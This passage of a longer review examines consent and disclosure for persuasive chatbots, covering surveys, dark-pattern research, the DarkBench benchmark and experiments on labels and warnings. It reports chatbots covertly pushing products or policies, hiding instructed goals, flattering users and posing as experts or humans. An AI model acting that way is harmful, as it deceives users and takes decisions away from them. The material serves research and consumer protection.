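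Some evidence supports the objection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion. But open persuasion can still be powerful. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot platform, and for some of them the chatbot covertly promoted a universal basic income. Eight weeks of this moved their views by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure that compares the shift with the normal spread of opinion, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved other participants' views by 0.36. The subject rarely came up naturally in the covert version, so the two treatments differed in more than secrecy, and the result cannot show that openness doesn't weaken persuasion.

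The usual reply to the objection is that influence most needs consent when announcing it would stop it from working. If the customer would reject the £45 plan on learning of the sales goal, the goal mattered to her decision, and hiding it took that decision away from her. This reply is convincing for the phone shop, but weaker where an announcement irritates people into dismissing good advice, because the announcement then also distorts their decision.

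People can sometimes avoid the dilemma by agreeing in advance to a type of influence without hearing about each instance. The smoker could let her coach choose when to encourage her without explaining the timing. Smids would limit such agreements to influences people can notice, so that they can reconsider whenever they like. This would allow coloured light on someone's wall but rule out subliminal messages, which she could never notice.

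### Unread terms and the alternatives

A more practical objection is that most online consent isn't real. Most people do not read terms and conditions, as Kane points out, and instead give what Jacobs, quoting the legal scholar Paul Bernal, calls "click-wrap consent". Custers adds that those who do read privacy policies often don't understand them, or find no option that matches what they want. Experiments with cookie banners suggest that the layout of the buttons alone can change how many people agree. Refusing is also difficult. Kane observes that someone can switch off location tracking in one app while another still needs it, and that giving up a smartphone means losing touch with other people.

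Jacobs thinks short, separate questions would largely solve this. They would help, but a person who uses twenty chatbots would have to answer many of them. Several other proposals would require less of her.

A duty of loyalty would require a company to act in the user's interest, roughly as a solicitor must for a client. The company could not use what users had confided to sell them something they didn't need. The duty suits a companion app or a personal assistant, which users treat as being on their side. It suits a shop less well, since customers don't expect a salesman to recommend a competitor, though a shop that calls its chatbot an "adviser" invites customers to think it is on their side.

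Limits on goals would rule out certain aims even if the user clicks to agree, such as promoting gambling to someone who has mentioned debts. They would protect people who don't read consent requests, but would overrule a few who would have agreed. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, goes further and proposes a fundamental right to "mental self-determination". Privacy and free expression protect a person's choice to withhold or express a thought, and this right would protect the process of forming one. It is hard to say which influences would violate it, because other people shape everyone's thinking all the time.

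A default of no persuasion would treat silence as refusal. The shop's chatbot would compare plans neutrally unless the customer asked for a recommendation from the sales team. Since some framing is unavoidable, the default could not ban all influence, but it could ban the chatbot from pursuing goals that the deployer has and the customer doesn't. This proposal looks the most promising for the phone shop because it protects the customer without requiring her to do anything. But the shop would have a strong incentive to keep asking her to switch the sales pitch on, and the quality of her consent would matter again.

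### What people accept in surveys

If individual consent is so hard to get, deployers and governments might rely on what most people find acceptable. In September 2015 the polling company GfK surveyed about 1,000 people each in Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary and Italy, and about 2,000 in the United Kingdom, on whether they approved of 15 hypothetical policies. On average, 77% approved of government information campaigns and 78% of compulsory labels on food. Default rules and similar measures averaged 55% approval, but majorities in every country rejected two of them, which would have charged people for carbon offsets or a Red Cross donation unless they opted out. Subliminal cinema advertisements against smoking and overeating got 42.5%. One of the information campaigns had the same health aims as these advertisements, so respondents cared about the method as well as the goal.

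Attitudes to personalisation also depend on its purpose. In late 2019 Dalia Research surveyed 1,065 people in Germany, 1,092 in Great Britain and 1,059 in the United States for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. It asked how acceptable it was for websites to personalise services using data about people and their past online activity. Personalised political advertising was unacceptable to 61% of respondents in both Germany and Great Britain and 51% in the United States, while 77% to 89% in each country accepted personalised shopping recommendations. Yet 64% to 75% in each country rated personalised services as more acceptable than the collection of the data behind them. The survey predates ChatGPT, but it supports asking people about goals and data separately.

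Results from recent polls on advertising in chatbots are less consistent, partly because the polls used different questions. YouGov's *Are British users open to seeing ads on generative AI platforms* reports that two-thirds of Britons who had recently used generative AI were open to ads. That figure combines the 21% who would accept ads to keep the tool free with the 45% who said it depended on how intrusive the ads were. Another 21% would rather use a paid or limited version. In the United States, Ipsos' *AI skepticism is still high, and ads could hurt trust even more* found that 63% expected ads to make them trust the results less, and 36% thought ads would make shopping simpler. The poll covered 1,085 adults in January 2026, according to eMarketer's *Most consumers say ads would undermine the trust they're placing in AI*.

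Johnson (2026), in *I'm one of America's top pollsters and I've got a warning*, reports that 41% of American adults find AI advertisements intrusive and another 33% say it depends on how personalised the targeting is. Johnson gives no sample size. Concern rises when the question mentions private conversations. Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI* (2026) reports a May 2026 Harris poll of 2,066 American adults, in which 72% were at least somewhat concerned about assistants using conversation data to target advertising. The company behind Adblock Plus commissioned the poll.

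People who keep using a service with advertisements may do so mainly because they don't want to pay. Forrester polled 409 users in the United States, Britain and Canada in February 2026 for *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*. The sample was not representative, but 83% said they would stay on free versions with advertisements, and only 6% would switch to a paid version. The same users objected to companies using their data without permission.

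None of these figures can replace the phone customer's consent. Respondents judged a general practice, usually without knowing who was behind it, and many answered "it depends" about the details that consent would have to settle. A person who tolerates a labelled advertisement has not accepted a hidden sales goal in a chatbot's answer. Even if 90% of customers were happy with the shop's chatbot, their approval would not authorise it to try to persuade any of the other 10%. Surveys are more useful for choosing defaults, because a default applies to people nobody has asked. On this evidence, a chatbot should not tailor political messages to a user unless she asks for it.

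## Experiments on dark patterns and disclosed nudges

A default of no persuasion protects people only if the deployer doesn't steer them into switching it off. The phone shop could show a large green button for "expert advice", which starts the sales pitch, and put the plain comparison of plans behind a small link marked "other options". Researchers measured how much such layouts affect people's choices on ordinary websites, mostly between 2019 and 2021. Research on manipulative chatbots grew out of that work.

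The designer Harry Brignull coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for website tricks that get people to buy or sign up for things they didn't mean to. Researchers now use it for any design that serves the provider by steering users towards choices they might not otherwise make.

### Shopping sites and consent banners

In *Dark Patterns at Scale*, Mathur, Acar and colleagues (2019) measured how common dark patterns were on about 11,000 popular shopping sites. An automated browser put products in the basket and went to the checkout, as a customer would, and collected text from about 53,000 product pages. The researchers grouped similar messages and inspected the groups by hand. They found 1,818 dark patterns on 1,254 sites, or about 11%, and more popular sites were more likely to have them. The true number was higher, because the researchers checked only text and missed tricks that rely on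 colour or size. On 183 sites the messages were deceptive, such as a "limited-time" discount that starts again when the customer reloads the page. Twenty-two outside companies supplied dark patterns ready-made, so shops didn't have to design their own.

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered American adults a dubious identity-theft protection service that participants believed they would have to pay for. When people could simply accept or decline, 11% signed up. A mild dark pattern recommended accepting and moved the option to decline to a later screen, and 26% signed up. An aggressive one also made people who kept declining sit through pages of information about identity theft, and 42% signed up.

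The aggressive design angered many participants, but the mild one didn't, even though it also more than doubled sign-ups. People with less education were more likely to give in to the mild design. A regulator who waits for complaints would therefore hear mostly about aggressive designs.

In Europe, similar designs spread through the banners that ask visitors to accept tracking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, requires consent to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) checked 680 popular British sites against three minimal conditions: consent required a clear action, refusing everything took no more clicks than accepting everything, and no optional box was ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three. Half had no "reject all" button anywhere, and about a third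 treated actions such as scrolling or simply visiting the site as consent. Sites that listed the companies receiving the data named a median of 315.

The same researchers then had 40 people in the United States install a browser extension that inserted consent banners into the pages they visited. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing the purposes of the tracking or the companies involved on the first page lowered consent by 8 to 20 points. Participants stayed on the first page in 93% of their interactions. When the researchers later showed them a record of their choices, 25 of the 40 said the choices did not fully match what they wanted.

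The study had only 40 participants, most of them young and with degrees. But Christine Utz and colleagues had found similar effects in experiments with over 80,000 users, which *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) describes as more comprehensive. In one comparison, preselecting the options raised acceptance from 0.16% to 83.55%. With a gap that large, the number of people who click "accept" is a very poor measure of how many want tracking.

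### Spotting a design and resisting it

People may fall for these designs because they don't notice them. In July 2020, Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues showed 406 British adults ten screens based on real services, nine of which contained dark patterns (*I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it*, 2021). Participants saw each screen for 10 to 40 seconds, then described anything on it that might influence them. Of the participants, 59% correctly identified the trick on at least five of the nine screens.

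Some tricks were much easier to spot than others. Of the participants, 84% recognised the trick in a hotel page's warning that only two rooms were left, and 71% recognised "confirmshaming", where the button for refusing has a label such as "No thanks, I like wearing lame clothes". Only 16% worked out what was wrong with a screen that obscured the option to delete an account. The researchers point out that people can notice an omission only if they already know what ought to be there. A phone customer whose chatbot never mentions the £12 plan has the same difficulty. Participants had also been told to look for tricks, so these figures probably overstate what people notice in daily life.

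After explaining each trick, the researchers asked participants how likely it was to influence them. People who knew in general that web design affects their behaviour expected to be influenced about as much as everyone else. Those who had spotted more of the tricks expected slightly less influence. The study did not test whether these predictions were right.

Participants rated autoplay, which starts the next episode of a series automatically, as the most influential of the nine designs. It was also the only one they found acceptable on average, so people can evidently accept an influence that they notice and expect to work.

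### Defaults that people know about

In experiments on announced nudges, researchers tell people that something is steering their choice. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what treatment someone wants if she becomes too ill to say. Some people received a form that favoured prolonging life unless they changed it, and others received one that favoured comfort. The researchers told participants about these defaults, either before or after they filled in the form, and let them revise their answers. The defaults still affected what people chose.

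*Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. Participants decided how much money to give towards reducing carbon emissions, and a preset amount raised their contributions. Telling them that the preset might influence them, what it was for, or both made no significant difference to its effect. The disclosure did not provoke a noticeable backlash either.

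At least for defaults, these results weaken Bovens's claim that nudges typically work better when people are unaware of them. They also weaken the argument that a nudge should be hidden because disclosure would stop it from working. Their implications for people's control are less clear, because the results can be read in two ways.

The favourable reading is that people learned about the nudge and endorsed it. Many participants may have been glad to give to a climate project and happy to have an amount suggested. If so, the announcement gave them meaningful control, because they could have rejected the suggestion but chose to accept it.

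On the other reading, people learned about the nudge but could not correct for it. A donor who knows that a preset of €8 might be raising her donation still doesn't know what she would have given without it. Someone who has never thought about end-of-life care may have no earlier preference to return to. The announcement would then be a formal control, which makes the nudge more honest but lets it influence people as much as before.

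We can't distinguish between these readings from an average, but asking people to work out their own view can help. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, found that people thought defaults were fairer when disclosed but were still influenced by them. Prompting people to spell out their preferences reduced the influence. If everyone had endorsed the default, that prompt should have changed little, so the less favourable reading is probably true of at least some people. The consent banner results also support this reading, since most of those participants said afterwards that they had wanted something else.

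Neither interpretation fully applies to the phone shop. The researchers had no financial stake in what people chose, whereas the shop earns more when the customer chooses badly. One sentence was also enough to explain how a default works, but the shop's chatbot can change tactics whenever the customer objects.

### From layout to language

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, applied the idea of dark patterns to chatbots. They started with categories from earlier research and revised them after reviewing 482 reported incidents involving chatbots or language models. They identified eleven patterns in five groups, and most of the patterns resemble something designers already did on screens.

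| What the pattern affects | In conversation | Related tricks on screens |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Padding answers, excessive flattery, simulated romantic or sexual intimacy | Obstructing the user's task, confirmshaming |
| Beliefs | Agreeing whatever the facts, undisclosed political slant | Confirmshaming, disguised advertisements |
| Privacy | Unprompted personal questions, profiling users from what they write | Getting people to share more than they intended |
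| Decisions | Favouring a brand, posing as a qualified expert | Slipping in products, impersonation |
| Transparency | Hiding the sources of training data, inventing reasons or references | Hidden information, misdirection |

Their definition includes patterns that nobody intended. Developers often train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so a model can learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. Including such patterns makes sense in a study of effects on users, though some philosophers would call them manipulative only in a looser sense. The list also stretches the term in places. For example, hiding which books a model was trained on may wrong their authors, but it is less clear how this steers the user.

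Shi and colleagues then interviewed 34 regular chatbot users aged 18 to 29. For each pattern, participants read a manipulative reply and a neutral reply to the same request, without being told which was which, and explained whether either felt manipulative. Of the 34, 31 noticed simulated intimacy and brand favouritism, and 29 noticed the chatbot posing as an expert. Only 19 noticed padding, 17 flattery and 15 the hidden training data. People tended to miss a pattern when it looked like ordinary politeness or thoroughness.

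The overall recognition rate is uncertain because the reported figures conflict. The researchers report that participants recognised the pattern in 310 of 374 cases, but also that the average participant recognised about 7.5 of the eleven, which would total only about 255. The higher figure may include cases in which people saw the problem after the interviewer had explained the pattern.

In 57 of those 310 cases, participants preferred the manipulative reply anyway. One participant knew that a chatbot's high estimate of her IQ was flattery but liked getting a definite number. Only one of the 31 people who recognised brand favouritism preferred the reply that recommended products. Based on this small sample, users seem more willing to forgive a chatbot that tries to please them than one that promotes products.

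Participants could compare the chatbot's reply with a neutral one, which people can rarely do in real conversations. In one scenario, a user had stopped taking her medication and the chatbot praised her spiritual courage. One participant found this "heart-warming" but felt deceived after reading the neutral reply, which recommended talking to a doctor.

People notice dark patterns far less in a live conversation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used dark patterns at set points. Although four of the five groups received some help with spotting them, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants flagged excessive agreement only 4% of the time, yet followed the chatbot's recommendation in 77% of those cases. They flagged 14% of the messages in which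 the chatbot posed as human, but followed its recommendations almost as often.

Participants in the interviews also disagreed about who was to blame. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 blamed the company, but when it invented academic references, 11 blamed the company and 13 blamed the model. A user who thinks "the AI just does that" may never complain to the company that could change the chatbot's behaviour.

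### DarkBench

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) measured how readily chatbots produce manipulative replies, using 660 prompts designed to draw out six dark patterns. Fourteen language models answered each prompt once, and three other models judged the 9,240 replies. The judges found the targeted pattern in 48% of replies on average.

| Pattern | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
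|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Trying to become the user's friend | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Suggesting that it is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring its developer's products | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Reinforcing the user's views at the expense of honesty | 13% |

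The prompts invited the behaviour, so these rates do not mean that half of ordinary chatbot conversations are manipulative. "Harmful generation" is also a doubtful category, since a user who asks for help with a crime and gets it has hardly been steered. Without it, the average would fall only slightly, to about 47%. One judge, Google's Gemini, was also more lenient than the others about brand bias in Gemini's own replies. The models tested are now old, and the newest were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024.

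The differences between developers are probably less outdated than the averages. Models from the same company tended to score alike, and overall rates of dark patterns ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Brand bias ranged from 1% in Mistral 7B to 64% in GPT-4. Kran and colleagues think the differences between developers may reflect each company's values and policies. If so, developers can choose to reduce dark patterns.

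But DarkBench tested the models without the private instructions that deployers add. The phone shop could choose the model with the lowest score and still tell it to push the £45 plan. DarkBench also scored only the models' replies and did not measure how those replies affected people.

### No fixed element to inspect or block

Because a dark pattern on a website stays where the designer put it, Mathur and colleagues could search thousands of shops for similar wording, and Nouwens and colleagues could count the clicks it took to refuse. EU law can forbid pre-ticked boxes because anyone can see whether a box on the page is ticked.

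*From Awareness to Action* (2023) proposes tools that let people alter dark patterns on the pages they visit. One such tool, Dark Pita, explains what a design is for and lets the user modify it. Fifteen people tried it for two weeks, but the trial did not measure whether it made them harder to influence.

Such a tool would be much harder to use on the phone shop's chatbot, because the chatbot writes a new pitch for every customer. It may pressure a customer in the same sentence that gives the price she asked for, so a filter that deleted the sentence would also delete her answer.

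It is also hard to ban a sentence whose effect depends on who reads it. "You could run out of data abroad on a smaller plan" is a useful warning to a customer who travels every month, but a scare tactic to one who never leaves the country. To tell which it was, a regulator would have to know what the chatbot knew about the customer. Some patterns are easier to ban. A rule against claiming a false professional licence would work in a chat much as it does elsewhere.

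Rules about buttons still apply to the interface around the conversation, such as the consent screen or the link for closing an account, but not to the conversation itself. For example, a companion app can have a good exit button and still plead with users to stay when they say goodbye.

An inspector could read the shop's fixed instruction to the chatbot and see the sales goal. If the pattern comes from training instead, there may be no such instruction, and the inspector would have to test the chatbot's behaviour, for example by simulating a thousand customers who each use four gigabytes a month and counting how many are told about the £12 plan. That would show how the chatbot usually treats people like the customer, but she would still need her own transcript to show what it did to her.

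## Experiments in which warnings weakened political persuasion

Unlike a transcript, which would help the phone customer only after the conversation, a warning could reach her before the chatbot starts its pitch. The shop would need to add only a few lines of text. In recent experiments on politics, telling people that a chatbot might be trying to persuade them substantially reduced how much it persuaded them, by about half on some estimates. Telling them only that it was an AI made little difference.

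### Labels that name only the author

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The groups with the AI label and with no label differed by only 0.11 points, and the 95% interval ruled out a difference of more than about two points either way.

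The label did change what people believed about the author. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed that an AI had written the message, compared with 31% of those who saw no label. But this didn't make the argument less persuasive to them overall. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical messages seem credible whoever writes them, and expect a label to matter more for messages that sound personal. Older participants were a partial exception. They moved about three points less when they thought the author was an AI than when they thought it was a human expert.

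Whether the persuader was described as an AI or an expert made no significant difference in conversation either. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts reject. Some participants were told they were talking to an AI and others to "an expert". Across both groups, confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. About a fifth of the "expert" group suspected that they were talking to an AI, but excluding them did not change the result.

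*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments with an AI label less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. Gallegos and colleagues point out that such judgments are a poor guide to whether people change their minds. But in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) conclude that chatbots reduce these beliefs despite people perceiving the chatbots as AI, which implies that this perception does reduce their influence somewhat.

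### Showing people the instructions

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr compared an AI label with a much fuller disclosure. They ran the experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 of the EU AI Act began requiring providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI. Each of 1,500 British adults rated their support for one of 60 policies, talked with a chatbot for two to six rounds, and rated the policy again. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade anyone. Participants knew that a campaign promoting the policy was behind the conversation.

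One group saw an ordinary chat window. A second group first saw a card saying that they would be talking to an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. For a third group, the card added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. This card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the order to hide its goal. The chatbot had no information about which version a participant had seen, so it could not adapt to the disclosure.

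| What participants saw | Rise in support, out of 100 | Knew they had talked to an AI | Openly disagreed in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points | 98% | 7.1% |
| AI label | 13.1 points | 99% | 7.5% |
| AI label, intent and instructions | 6.3 points | 99% | 15.5% |

The first two groups moved by almost the same amount, but that alone does not show that the label was useless, because an experiment can easily miss a small effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test to check whether they could rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction, a limit they set before collecting data. They could do so if the 90% interval lay entirely within that limit. After adjustment for people's starting views, the difference was 0.06 points, with an interval from -1.97 to 2.08, so they could rule out a larger effect. The limit was fairly generous, at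 nearly 30% of the 12.6-point shift, but the result would have held with a limit of 2.1 points.

The researchers think the label gave people no new information. Nearly everyone recognised the chatbot as an AI without a label, and 29.5% of those who saw no label later wrongly recalled seeing one. The second group did notice the label, since 97.8% of them recalled it correctly. The researchers' explanation is probably incomplete, because the label in the American experiment informed many readers and still had no detectable effect. People seem to find little reason to doubt an argument just because a machine wrote it, and they have a better reason when they know that somebody set the machine to change their minds.

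The fuller disclosure lowered persuasion by 6.8 points compared with the label alone, and the estimated effect was a reduction for all 60 policies. About a fifth of those shown the fuller disclosure did not correctly recall it afterwards. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that it lowered persuasion by about 8.6 points among people who took it in. Participants shown the fuller disclosure looked harder for flaws in the arguments, found the conversation more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they were not significantly angrier. More than twice as many wrote something like "I'm not convinced" during the chat. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

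The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. The stated goal may have made people cautious, or they may have been put off by reading that the chatbot had been told to hide it. The researchers tested only one model and one style of persuasion. They also chose policies on which chatbots had been especially persuasive in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, although the disclosure worked about as well for the half of these policies on which people were harder to persuade as for the other half.

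Participants also had to look at the card for at least ten seconds and stay for two rounds of conversation, whereas a real voter could skip the card or close the window. The experiment therefore couldn't test whether disclosure makes people leave, which may be one of its most useful effects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect might fade as people get used to such notices. They quoted the chatbot's real instructions, but a deployer could publish misleading ones, so they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

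### A general warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a much vaguer warning, which any chatbot could carry. It explained that language models make mistakes, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked for at least three exchanges with a chatbot that argued against their initial view. (If they had started near the middle of the scale, the researchers picked the direction at random.)

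In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Some of them saw a specific warning, which added that the chatbot had instructions to make them agree, or disagree, with the statement they were discussing.

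Across both experiments, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by an average of 48.1% (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%), based on the percentage reductions across topics and conditions. On a 100-point scale, the warnings reduced the change by 2.1 points, while the average change without a warning was 8.4 points, which would suggest a reduction of only about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and experiments differently, and the 8.4 figure is very uncertain (interval 0.5 to 16.3). The warnings clearly worked, but the estimate that they halved the change is less exact than its narrow interval suggests.

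Warnings made people harder to persuade without making them noticeably more distrustful of AI in general. Trust in generative AI fell by 0.8 points more with a warning than without one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Orchinik and Rand did not run an equivalence test, but the confidence interval makes an additional fall of more than about 2.4 points unlikely.

The specific warning did no better than the general one. In the second experiment, the specific warning lowered persuasion by 3.5 points and the general warning by 3.2, though the general warning's effect fell just short of statistical significance. This weakens the claim that people must know a chatbot's exact goal before they can resist it. The British experiment could not test this claim because it had no group with a general warning.

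Telling people the exact goal may still matter. Each of those two estimates had an interval more than six points wide, so the experiment could have missed a useful difference between the warnings. Participants could also probably work out the goal themselves. If someone supports the death penalty and the chatbot keeps giving reasons to oppose it, its position is obvious after a message or two. The phone customer has no such clue, because a recommendation for the £45 plan can look like neutral advice. Warnings also changed little in some experiments on shopping and flattery.

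General warnings would have another weakness if they became common. They apply equally to honest and biased chatbots, so a customer who saw them everywhere would have as much reason to doubt a fair comparison of phone plans as a sales pitch. If she knew each chatbot's exact goal, she could discount only the sales pitch, and she would have something specific to complain about.

### Older research on forewarning

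Psychologists studied warnings long before persuasive chatbots existed. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) combined the results of experiments in which people were warned that they were about to receive a message they would disagree with. In 17 comparisons, the warning reduced the message's effect by 0.38 standard deviations on average. But in the seven studies that allowed the comparison, people who received both a warning and a message still ended up closer to the message's position than people who received neither.

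The content of the warning made little difference. The reduction was 0.45 standard deviations when the warning mentioned only the intent to persuade, 0.42 when it gave only the topic and position, and 0.39 when it gave all of this. These results fit the finding that general and specific warnings about chatbots work about equally well.

Whether people cared about the topic mattered far more. Warnings produced strong resistance (0.92 standard deviations) when the message concerned something that would soon affect the participants, such as new exams at their own university. When the topic concerned them less, the effect was close to zero. Distracting people between the warning and the message also removed the effect. The longer gap that Fransen and colleagues favour increased resistance in three studies, but all three used topics that mattered to the participants. A warning may therefore do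 little for a phone customer who is in a hurry or doesn't much care about tariffs.

Warnings sometimes moved people towards a persuasive message's position before it arrived. This tended to happen when people cared little about the topic, particularly if they thought the source was an expert. Wood and Quinn suspect that people shifted early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared when the researchers cancelled the message.

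### Training people to resist

In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a tutorial instead of a warning. The tutorial, called LLMimic, takes about 15 minutes and has people play the part of a language model in training. They predict the next word in a text, imitate sample answers to questions, and then choose between pairs of answers to earn a reward. Examples show how a model can pick up stereotypes, appeal to emotion and tailor its persuasion to the user. A control group watched a video about the history of AI.

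The 274 participants, all US residents, then talked with one of three chatbots, none of which discussed politics. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another asked for money for no particular cause, and a third helped people choose a hotel while promoting certain "Featured" ones. Participants knew they would not lose real money. The chatbots succeeded with 59.4% of the control group and 48.2% of the people who had done the tutorial, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People rated their own understanding of AI more highly after the tutorial, but these ratings did not predict who resisted, so it is unclear why the tutorial worked.

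The tutorial seems to have weakened both good and bad appeals. The success rate fell from 76% to 69% for the charity and from 32% to 26% for the chatbot that had no cause. These groups were small, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may make people more resistant to persuasion in general, whether legitimate or manipulative.

The researchers also see some signs that people became more discerning. Among participants who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot without a cause ($43 against $61). However, only 11 people in each group paid the chatbot without a cause. The researchers also note that the tutorial made people rate the hotel chatbot as more truthful. This is not very reassuring, since their own analysis found that its messages relied heavily on biased information and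 appeals to scarcity.

### Whether less persuasion means more control

All these experiments count a smaller effect on people's opinions or choices as protection. That makes sense when a chatbot is misleading them, but a warning can also lead people to dismiss something true and useful. Suppose a voter's support for a policy is 50 out of 100, and a chatbot would move her to 63 without a warning and 56 with one. If she would settle on 52 after hearing the best arguments from every side, the warning leaves her closer to that view, but if she would settle on 62, it leaves her further away. None of the experiments measured what participants would have thought with full information, so they cannot show which case is more common.

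The chatbot in the British experiment was mostly accurate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used other AI models to extract 12,681 factual claims from its messages and check them against the web. Of these claims, 95.7% counted as accurate, compared with 62% for GPT-4o in the experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The intent disclosure therefore mainly weakened persuasion that relied on accurate claims. Accurate claims can still give a one-sided picture, so it is sensible for people to discount them when they learn that the chatbot was instructed to argue for one side. But nobody knows whether discounting them by half was too much or too little.

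Older research gives some reason to doubt that warnings make people examine arguments carefully. Wood and Quinn attribute resistance mainly to biased thinking, in which people respond to a warning by defending what they already believe. After a warning, people's resistance did not differ significantly between weak and strong arguments. If they had been examining the arguments carefully, they should have resisted the weak ones more, although there were too few studies to rule out such a difference.

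DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a warning can also protect a mistaken belief from correction. Their 2,144 American participants each held a belief about economics that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1, instructed not to deceive or invent evidence, argued for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added details of political donations by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photograph of Altman with a leading politician from that party.

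This version cut the correction of the mistaken beliefs by 28% and lowered trust in AI. Without a warning, 34% of people who had held the belief strongly gave it up completely, compared with 22% after the strongest warning. Participants who saw that warning also wrote and argued more. The British participants argued more after the intent disclosure too, so arguing back does not in itself show better judgment. The comparison is limited because DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about political bias and appealed to their party loyalty, and did not reveal the chatbot's instructions.

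Orchinik and Rand accept that the aim should be to make people more discerning, not just more sceptical. They argue that their warning did not significantly reduce trust in AI, which suggests it was at least partly targeted. This evidence is limited, though, since someone can keep trusting AI in general and still reject a good argument from a particular chatbot. They also note that most of their political questions have reasonable arguments on both sides, and that warnings might work differently for factual beliefs.

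Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that disclosure would make chatbots less persuasive when governments and other institutions use them to inform the public, and that it might turn people against those institutions. They favor disclosure partly because of its effect on opinions, but also because, like Susser and colleagues, they object to the concealment itself. On that view, people should know a chatbot's purpose even if some of them then discount its arguments too heavily.

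This is a better reason to disclose intent than the fall in persuasion. The phone customer who knows about the sales goal can decide whether to stay, what to check and how far to trust the recommendation. It is a weaker reason to give a general warning, which gives her no information about the chatbot she is using.

Researchers could test directly whether a warning improves people's judgment. In the phone shop, they could give the same sales chatbot to customers who use four gigabytes a month and to frequent travellers who would benefit from the £45 plan. A good warning would lead far fewer light users to buy that plan, while most travellers would still choose it.

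## Experiments in which labels changed little: shopping and flattery

The experiment closest to the phone shop involved e-books and is reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book, which they expected to receive. The catalogue contained 5,495 real titles, and the researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books on display to be "sponsored". A chatbot instructed to promote these books did so very effectively, and labelling them made little difference.

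### A chatbot that sells books

Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others used a chatbot that showed five books at a time, one of them sponsored. The chatbot ran on one of five models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

| Set-up | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Detection accuracy |
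|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Persuading chatbot with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Persuading chatbot that avoids suspicion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

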